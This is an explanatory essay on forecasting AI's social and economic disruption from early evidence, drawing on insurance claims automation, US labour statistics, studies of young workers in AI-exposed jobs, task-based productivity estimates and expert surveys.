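# Forecasting the social disruption of advanced AI from its early effects

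## What does it mean to judge AI's later effects by its early ones?

Forecasters of AI's social effects try to predict how advanced AI will affect jobs, the economy, security and public life, and how much disruption it will cause. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work. Disruption means change fast or large enough to hurt people or institutions before they have adjusted. Nobody has yet seen a society adjust to advanced AI, so forecasters rely on the effects of weaker systems so far, and they disagree about how much weight to give this evidence.

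At the end of 2026, AI models do work that was out of reach a year earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives some examples of how fast they have improved. In December 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In February 2026 OpenAI described a new coding model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The RAND researchers also had language models write most of their study's prose in late 2025, then spent many rounds correcting errors that included citations to papers that did not exist. Developers have since released stronger models than these.

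The US economy looks ordinary. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment low because immigration is down and baby boomers are retiring. In Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026), the bank economist Bill Adams said of the same week's figures on job openings, "The AI Jobspocalypse this is not," but added that AI was restraining hiring in some industries and creating jobs in others.

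AI may matter less than its abilities suggest, or most of its effects may not have arrived yet. Choosing between these explanations requires an account of how abilities lead to effects.

### From capability to effect

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is people and organisations using AI in their work. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through the economy, including the reorganisation that makes it profitable. Most of the effects on wages, prices, employment and politics come only after diffusion. Sarma and colleagues use a similar sequence and point out that computer scientists usually forecast the capability while economists forecast the transformation that follows. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

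Insurance claims show that AI can do part of a job without necessarily being able to do the rest. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, the US government's guide to the occupation, these workers inspect damage, interview claimants and witnesses, decide whether the policy covers the loss, look for fraud, and negotiate the settlement. Software can already estimate a payout from photographs of the damage. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system that goes further, which the insurer uses in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils in a power cut. It has seven AI agents (programs that each carry out part of a task), including one that checks that the policy covers spoilage and another that checks that there really was a storm. An AI that can do this cannot necessarily question a witness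 about a kitchen fire.

At the adoption link, an insurer uses the system on real claims and decides how far to trust it. Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time for the spoilage claims. But it uses the system only for claims below $500, and a person makes the final payout decision, according to the trade outlet Insurance News. Allianz has automated more in German pet insurance, where software handled 49.7% of claims from start to finish in 2025 and passed uncertain cases to staff, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Lemonade, an insurer built around AI from its founding, had automated 55% of its claims by March 2025, an executive told Claims Journal (2025). These are the companies' own figures, and they count a vet's bill and a collapsed roof as one claim each, so half of all claims may be a much smaller part of the work.

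The first difficulty in judging AI's later effects by its early ones is that companies adopt it slowly. GEICO, one of the largest American car insurers, runs more than 600 older computer systems that barely communicate with one another, and most executives in a survey by the reinsurer Munich Re were holding back serious investment in AI until the return became clearer. Both points come from Lemonade, which competes with these companies and benefits from the comparison, but both are plausible. An older insurer has to connect its records, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim before a system like Allianz's saves it much money.

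The effects can appear in several places, including some where people don't look. Customers may have their insurance claims paid sooner. Some effects don't involve replacing staff. For example, the reinsurer Swiss Re says its claims software found hundreds of chances to recover money that human adjusters had missed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. Other effects appear in hiring long before anyone loses a job.

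The links can run both ways. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who argue that AI is a "normal technology" and will spread gradually, hold that developers often cannot improve a system until people have used it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blogger's commentary on their argument, illustrates this with two cases. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after about three hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have needed some twenty years of road trials. Claims handling probably involves both kinds of task. A developer can test in an office how well a system reads invoices, but can learn how well it handles angry claimants only by using it with real ones.

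Not every effect passes through every link. A dangerous capability can matter before many people have it, so Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on capability and labour policy on observed effects. Even in insurance, a swindler can use AI to fake a photograph of a dented car whether or not any insurer has modernised.

Adaptation means changes in institutions, rules, skills and defences that reduce harm from a technology or let people benefit from it, and it can happen at any point along the way. Allianz adapts when it sends doubtful cases to a person. State insurance regulators adapt too. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, has been piloting a tool in 12 states for examining how insurers use AI, as Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues describe in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The association holds that existing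 insurance law applies whether a person or an algorithm decides, according to Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. Such a rule may slow adoption by adding paperwork, or speed it up by letting insurers know what they will be held responsible for.

The disruption from job losses depends on their speed as well as their size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects claims jobs to fall from 389,700 in 2025 to 367,900 in 2035, or about 2,200 a year. It also expects about 21,600 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. At that pace, insurers could cut the jobs without dismissing anyone. If a fifth of the jobs, about 78,000, disappeared in a single year, ordinary departures would cover less than a third of the loss.

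### Three ways of reasoning from the present

Extrapolation means predicting later values of something by extending its past or present values. In arguments about AI, it matters a great deal which trend someone extends.

Some people infer from AI's small effects so far that its later effects will also be small. They are relying on outcomes rather than promises, but they have to assume that the same process will govern the later effects and that no large change is building up out of sight. The employment figures for November 2026 reflect decisions that employers made over months or years, many of them about models that developers have since replaced. In an opinion piece for Asia Times, Nilesh Jasani, who runs the company GenInnov, accepts a finding by two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, that AI had limited effects on employment in the period they studied. But he calls the finding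 "almost certainly misleading as a guide to the future", because he thinks present use reflects people's hesitation more than what the technology can do.

Jasani then extrapolates from AI's capabilities rather than its early effects, and infers the later effects from those. Jasani argues that AI abilities double every few months and that companies' reluctance to use them will disappear as soon as a competitor uses AI to undercut everyone else on price. This argument holds only if success in tests carries over to real work and companies can reorganise quickly once they want to. GEICO's 600 systems cast doubt on the second condition. A rival's low prices would give the company a strong reason to hurry, but it would still have to connect its records. It might lose customers to insurers like Lemonade instead, which would also be a large effect, though a slower one than installing new software.

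Another approach is to set both lines aside and look at how earlier technologies went. Electricity is the usual example. It is a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy and keeps improving, and the gains in American factory productivity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Such a precedent is a useful guide only if AI shares whatever caused the delay. Sarma and colleagues doubt that the delays will be as long for AI. A developer can deliver software worldwide over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own installation.

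The US government's official job projections rest on precedent. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain that the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats AI like other technologies and assumes that technological change will keep its past overall pace. Its methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change". The paper gives the example of self-driving lorries, which many people in the 2010s expected to put truck drivers out of work. The Bureau did not allow for this in its projections, and the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. In another example, the Bureau did allow for the effect of digital cameras, projecting that jobs in photographic processing would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014.

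In the camera case, the Bureau correctly predicted that employment in photographic processing would fall, and Machovec and colleagues present this as a success. But the fall was nearly three times as large as projected. Employment dropped by two-thirds over that decade, from 86,300 to 28,800. The Bureau underestimated the fall even though it had spotted the technology in good time and could see a clear path for it into shops and homes.

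It is hard to say which of the two cases claims adjusting resembles. Customers already send in photographs and invoices, so AI fits into an existing process, much as digital cameras did. But disputed claims can end up in court, and regulators take an interest, which is closer to the case of lorries. The Bureau has projected a mild decline in jobs for adjusters, examiners and investigators, first of 4.4% between 2023 and 2033 and now of 5% between 2025 and 2035. The projection hardly changed, although AI changed a good deal in the meantime. That may turn out to be sound judgement, but a forecaster who assumes the usual pace of change would get a steady number whether or not it was right.

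### How early effects mislead

Early effects can understate later ones because some effects of AI take time to appear. A company that spends two years connecting its databases has the costs of AI and few of the savings, so its staffing in that period is very little guide to what will follow. Claims work also has a longer lag. Postings for junior adjusters have fallen by close to 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs in general, while demand for senior adjusters has held up, according to Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI*. Jobs that are never advertised don't show up as layoffs. If insurers stop training beginners, the shortage of experienced adjusters for a bad hurricane season may not appear for ten years.

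Thresholds are a different mechanism, because with them even a perfectly up-to-date measurement would mislead. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* compares a virus that infects 0.9 people per patient, and so dies out, with one that infects 1.1 and sweeps through a population. If each starts with 1,000 cases, the weaker virus causes about 810 new cases in the second round of infection and the stronger about 1,210, so someone counting cases early on would see two rather similar outbreaks. In the twentieth round, the weaker virus causes about 120 new cases and the stronger about 6,700.

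Jasani applies the idea to work. When AI can do 40% of an analyst's tasks, the analyst keeps the job and the statistics show no losses. At 60%, the analyst mostly reviews AI output and still keeps the job. At 75%, the remaining tasks no longer justify a salary, and the firm restructures all at once. The percentages are invented for illustration, and the sudden change depends on there being only one analyst. A firm with ten could pool their remaining tasks, and at 40% it might already need only six, unless cheaper analysis brought in more business. Job losses would arrive suddenly only if something prevented this pooling, such as clients who will deal only with the analyst they know.

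Early effects can also overstate what is coming, and claims adjusting is again the best example. Chris Martin of Glassdoor and Feliz Aidala of Indeed analysed the trade and found that claims adjusters were the workers most critical of AI, with 98% of their Glassdoor comments on the subject negative (Carrier Management, 2026). The industry lost 13,100 jobs in a year, about 21% of the total. Martin and Aidala suggest that adjusters may be "another canary in the coal mine of AI job disruption" (Claims Journal, 2026).

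Those numbers are alarming, but they need context. The 21% refers only to the claims-adjusting industry, which employed 65,700 people in September 2023. The whole occupation is about six times that size, and most adjusters work directly for insurers, agencies and government. Job postings for adjusters are down 55% from a peak just after the pandemic, but postings across the whole labour market are also down 36% from their peak. Insurance Business notes that cost pressures, changing claims volumes and a general hiring slowdown may all have contributed. It also reports that 49% of insurers expect to add staff over the next year, while 11% expect to cut. A quiet year for storms would by itself reduce the need for field adjusters. The comments are good evidence that adjusters are worried and dislike the tools, which is a real effect, but weak evidence of how many adjusters insurers will need.

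A manager who has to cut costs after a poor year may attribute layoffs to AI because that sounds like progress, and people then cite them as an effect of AI when they would have happened anyway. Some real effects are also temporary. A firm may stop hiring while it works out how to use a new system, then start again. Good effects can be temporary too. According to the Los Angeles Times, the boom in AI investment was increasing hiring in factories and construction in late 2026, but those jobs come from building AI's infrastructure and may not last once it is built.

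So the same fall in adjusting jobs could be the start of something like the collapse in photographic processing, or a temporary downturn in one small industry. Later figures can help us tell which. If AI is the main cause, the job losses should spread from specialist adjusting firms to insurers' own claims departments, be largest in work on the simple claims that software already handles, and persist when storms push the volume of claims back up.

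## How much disruption has AI caused so far?

AI has not caused enough job losses to show up in the main US economic statistics. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, down from 4.6% a year earlier, which was then the highest rate since 2021, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Unemployment rate rises, signaling weakness in the economy*. New claims for unemployment benefit, where layoffs show up first, fell to 181,000 in Thanksgiving week, the lowest figure since 1969, when the labour force was about half its present size. The holiday lowered the count a little, but claims had been falling throughout 2026, as the economist Ben Ayers points out in Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

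The loss of 6,000 jobs in November is not statistically significant. The government estimates employment from a sample of employers, and a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The average for the year is a steadier guide. Employers added about 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025 but far below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because of the same margin of error, AI could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs in a month without a detectable change in the national total.

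The fall in unemployment since 2025 does not show that AI is harmless either, because other factors also affected the unemployment rate. The 2025 figures came after tens of thousands of federal workers took a resignation offer, and while tariffs were discouraging companies from hiring. Retirements and lower immigration also hold unemployment down, and 178,000 people left the labour force in November 2026.

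A large investment boom is adding factory and construction jobs. Spending on data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). By then, factories had added 101,000 jobs, after losing 113,000 in 2025, and construction firms had added 95,000, after losing 4,000, though data centres account for only part of these gains. Rising interest rates work against job growth, and economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate to about 4.1% in December. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics forecasts that job growth will slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027 because of higher borrowing costs and companies' use of AI. If he is right, it will be hard to say how much of the slowdown each factor caused.

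### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld in the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI and 25,107 to market and economic conditions, according to a German summary, *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). The AI figure was more than 16 times October's, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). It can change this much in a month because it depends on the announcements of a few large companies.

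Until November, the firms that blamed AI for layoffs had mostly been technology companies, but that month they included consumer-goods makers and insurers. Procter & Gamble plans to cut the workforce that makes and supplies its products by 20% to 30% by 2030. The insurer Allstate also announced cuts, and insurance companies together announced 5,711 job cuts, the most in any month on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. This is a first sign that the losses among claims adjusters might spread from specialist firms to the insurers themselves, although Blumenfeld does not separate claims staff from other employees.

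These numbers are still small. Employers attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, fewer than the number of Americans who filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the quiet Thanksgiving week alone. Some of the plans run for years, and companies will carry out some of them by not replacing people who leave.

AI's share of announced job cuts rose from under 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to about 21% in the same months of 2026. Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the 2025 period, according to BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025). Part of the rise comes from a fall in cuts announced for other reasons, which roughly halved. Some industries announced more cuts than in 2025, but government announced 92% fewer. If cuts for other reasons had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 11%, still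 more than double its 2025 share.

It is hard to know whether companies that attribute job cuts to AI are giving the true reason, since they have a motive to blame it for ordinary cost-cutting. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts these cuts, told Marketplace that Procter & Gamble and Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied," their cuts to AI, so even classifying a cut as AI-related can take some interpretation. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast sensibly recommend checking whether the employer can name the work that AI will change. Procter & Gamble goes some way towards meeting this test by naming a department.

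But announcements also leave out a lot, such as reduced hiring. Ryan Close, who runs a Chicago company that makes cocktail machines, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools have let him limit hiring and that he plans no layoffs. Senior staff fell from 50% to 10% of his workforce in five years, as he needed fewer of them and hired more juniors to manage the tools.

### How many people and firms use it

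About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). Use by employees looks higher. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

The two sets of figures are consistent because they count different things. The Census Bureau's figure counts a corner shop and a bank equally, and many employees use AI whether or not their employer has adopted it. In Denmark, about 41% of workers in highly exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work when their employer neither encouraged it nor provided a tool or training. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one, but only 28% did so daily. Daily use is the better measure of how much work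 has changed, and by that measure most jobs have changed little.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Since AI models improved a great deal over that year, this is some of the best evidence that capability turns into results slowly. However, the question was only whether AI had affected profit at all, so the share would also stay flat if the same companies were gaining much more than before.

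### Young workers in exposed jobs

To separate AI's effect on employment from other causes, economists compare jobs by their exposure to AI. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If AI is reducing employment, it should do so first in the more exposed jobs.

The best-known study of this kind is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), whose latest version covers data through June 2026. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers, and followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They found no widespread job losses among workers of all ages combined. Employment grew about 6% overall and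 about 4% in the most exposed group.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in base pay. Jasani, the company founder who thinks AI's small effects so far are misleading, warned in Asia Times that people who keep their jobs may lose the extra pay their skills used to bring. That has not yet shown up in salaries, though the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some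 of the most exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tied the pattern more closely to AI using Anthropic's index of how people use its model Claude, which sorts conversations by type of work and by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. They found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall similarly where people mostly work with the model. The effect weakened with age. The researchers suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and adds to knowledge gained from experience.

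There are three reasons to doubt that AI accounts for the full 19%. One is education. Exposed jobs mostly go to graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations. Comparing only the most and least exposed groups gave a gap of 18%, which fell to 9% after controlling for education. The 9% figure is too low if graduates do worse because AI is good at what they learned, since controlling for education then removes part of AI's effect. It is closer to the right figure if they do worse because the pandemic disrupted their studies. Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

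The trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, rising about 13 percentage points relative to other jobs, and have since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by late 2022, could be a return to normal. That doesn't explain the other 17, and neither do interest rates, since the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

The third problem, which I would weigh most heavily, is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey.

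For 2022 to 2024, the years both sources cover, exposed young workers fell behind by about 13 points in the payroll data and by about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The gaps are similar at professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points, but differ in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some of the missing graduates may be working for small companies outside the payroll data. The fall in hiring at white-collar firms looks real, but the 19% probably overstates the effect on the whole economy.

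Even the full 19% would amount to a small share of total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 points in those two groups comes to about 12% of the age group's jobs, or at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, over three and a half years. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the work, the three economists write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

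### Workers and firms that use AI

Exposure shows where AI could matter, but not which firms use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the source of the Danish figures on chatbot use, has data on both exposure and use. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in chatbot users' pay after ChatGPT's release with the change for similar non-users. Comparing changes matters because users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but had already done so before the release.

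Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models* (2025), ruled out effects above 1%. They also found no effect for daily chatbot users or for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% said AI had not changed their earnings.

Work itself did change. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some had entirely new ones, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting AI-written homework. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings, but too few moved to affect the average.

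Like the United States, Denmark has lost early-career jobs in several occupations exposed to AI. But the share of young workers fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that, even at the edge of their margin of error, chatbot adoption could explain only 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in that share.

This is a serious challenge to the view that AI is behind the fall in junior hiring, but an employer might stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI because it expects AI to do their work soon. Such a firm would be in the comparison group, and Humlum and Vestergaard accept that this would push their estimates of the difference between adopters and non-adopters towards zero. They reply that almost no non-users report any effect on their earnings, and that the 11 occupations have kept a stable 20% share of hours worked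 in the economy. The first reply doesn't help much, because a survey of people in work misses graduates who weren't hired. The second is better evidence against a large overall loss, though a stable total could still hide a fall limited to young workers.

### Why the studies disagree

Two other groups have looked for effects across the whole US labour market and found little. The Budget Lab at Yale uses the government's monthly household survey to track how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) measured exposure to AI partly by what people use Claude for, and found no systematic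 rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each method would miss a different kind of effect. If job losses among young people in exposed occupations equal about 1% of all jobs, the mix of occupations would shift by about one percentage point over several years, which is hard to tell from ordinary change. Unemployment among exposed workers is a poor measure of a hiring slowdown, because a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. The household survey is also small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it too noisy to follow young workers in particular occupations.

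The Danish study could have missed a small effect on adopting firms. About 43% of workers said their employers encouraged chatbots. If these employers had cut hours by 2%, the largest cut consistent with the data, the loss would be about 0.9% of hours in the 11 occupations and less than 0.2% of hours in the Danish economy. The study also doesn't cover anything after December 2024, including the spread of AI agents that can do long tasks with little supervision. Timing can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because the American gap was already large in the payroll data for 2024.

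The payroll study can also overstate the jobs lost to AI. When a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a waiter instead, employment falls in an exposed job and rises in a less exposed one, so comparing the two counts the same person twice. The study would miss an effect that was equally strong in every occupation, although AI is unlikely to have had such an effect.

The studies suggest that AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for some office jobs. The reduction could be close to zero and is unlikely to be more than about 1% of all jobs. The strongest evidence for an effect is that the fall in hiring is concentrated where people use AI to replace work, but the strongest evidence against it is that Danish firms that adopted AI behaved like those that did not. Repeating the Danish study with 2026 data would do more to settle the question than another year of American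 payroll figures, because it could show whether the firms that now use agents hire fewer juniors.

### Effects outside work

Some effects on daily life have spread faster than those on employment. A third of young people have used AI as a companion and 68% have asked it for advice, according to a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI companions may make people lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to use them, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI has not generally replaced friends. The study is good evidence of how many young people use AI in this way, but to measure harm, researchers would have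 to follow the same people over several years, starting before they first used a companion.

Music streaming offers a clearer case of harm. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening, and in 2025 up to 85% of their plays were fraudulent. Streaming services generally share out their revenue according to how often people play each track, so a fraudster who uploads thousands of cheap songs and has bots play them takes money from real musicians. Deezer now labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. If the 2025 rate of fraud still holds, fake plays of AI music make up at most about 2.5% of listening on the service. AI's effect on music therefore looks much larger when measured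 by uploads than by what people choose to hear.

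## How do forecasters get from present effects to future ones?

Studies like the Danish one measure what AI had done by a certain date. To predict what it will do by 2035 or 2050, economists mostly either add up the savings from AI on individual tasks or ask well-informed people for their estimates. Forecasters using the same method have reached very different answers, often from the same evidence.

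### Adding up the savings on tasks

The task-based method relies on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task gets cheaper, the whole economy gains roughly the task's share of total costs multiplied by the saving on that task. If processing invoices makes up 1% of the cost of everything a country produces, and software halves that cost, the country can produce the same things for about 0.5% less. To estimate the effect of AI, forecasters multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the labour saving on each task, and then by labour's share of the cost. This gives the gain in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

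The best-known estimate of this kind is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up 19.9% of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of these within ten years. Early experiments with call-centre staff and writers pointed to an average saving of 27%, and labour made up 57% of the cost. The four numbers give

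0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007,

or a gain of 0.7% over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, too little for anyone to notice in the growth figures.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used the same formula and got a gain of about 20%. Merali, an economist at Yale, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave each of them either one of 13 AI models or no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and participants earned a fixed fee for each acceptable piece of work. Those with AI earned 81.3% more per minute. Newer models helped more, and each year of progress cut the time a task took by about 8%. If that trend continues for five years, workers with AI will be 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.75 times as productive as workers without it, a rise of 175.1%. Merali took this as the average for the coming decade and calculated

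0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20.

Merali's figure for the saving is 6.5 times Acemoglu's, and leaving out the 23% multiplies the result by another 4.3. Merali leaves it out because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages, but firms have other costs when they use AI. GEICO, for example, would have to connect its 600 computer systems. Including the 23% would reduce the gain to 4.6%, so the result depends on how many firms adopt AI almost as much as on how well AI works.

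The 175.1% is a rise in output per minute, not a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the time. Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, for which the two measures are nearly equal. For large changes, economists often use the natural logarithm of the speed-up, here 1.01, which assumes that each task keeps its share of total spending. With this method, Merali's inputs give a gain of about 11.5%. But the gain by the end of the decade depends on how good AI is in the tenth year, not the fifth. On Merali's trend, workers would be 4.2 times as fast by then, which gives a gain of about 16%. So 20% looks somewhat high, but both corrected figures are still more than 15 times Acemoglu's.

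The measured saving is the input most likely to go out of date. Labour's share of costs changes slowly. The estimate of exposed tasks dates from 2023 and is probably too low by now, but Merali still used it. The saving tripled between the early experiments and Merali's, although part of the difference may come from the kind of work. Merali's participants had only text chatbots. They gained $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but only $0.34 on tasks that involved other software, a gain that could be due to chance. AI agents can now operate much of this software, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a larger saving.

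The saving also depends on how people use AI's work. On the analysis and writing tasks, graders gave the best models more than 6 out of 7 when the models worked alone. People using those models made the work worse, averaging about 4.3, no better than people using much weaker models. A firm that let the best models do these tasks alone could get better work and a larger saving without any improvement in AI.

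Better measurement can lower the estimate too. In November 2025 Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI, and found a time saving of about 80%. If the whole economy adopted AI over ten years, this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly doubling it. The estimate left out the time people spend checking Claude's answers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic later cut the growth estimate by about half after counting how often Claude fails. When businesses sent work to Claude through its programming interface, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks of under an hour and 45% of those of over five hours.

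Economists who use the same formula can therefore disagree widely. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also applied it in 2024 and expected AI to add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, at least seven times as much as Acemoglu did. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference to their inputs. All of these estimates leave out new products and faster scientific research, because the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks.

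### Asking experts

Forecasters can also use expert elicitation, asking experts to weigh everything at once, including effects that no formula covers. The experts give numerical estimates, often with ranges, so that others can check them later.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the researchers' list of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little.

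Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and shortens years of research to months or days, while robots can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today.

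Economists gave the moderate scenario an average probability of 47%, the slow one 39% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%. Respondents then forecast the economy based on their overall view, and again assuming each of the three scenarios in turn. The table compares the overall forecasts with those for the rapid scenario. Growth is the average for 2045 to 2049.

| Median forecast for around 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
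|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, overall view | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour-force participation, overall view | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Labour-force participation, rapid scenario | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, overall view | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, rapid scenario | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

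Most economists expect AI to advance a great deal but forecast US growth of 2.5% a year to 2029, almost the same as the 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Their forecast looks reasonable so far. Wall Street economists expect growth of 2.6% in 2026 and 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). But we can infer little from this about AI's effect on productivity, because much of the recent growth has come from spending on AI infrastructure.

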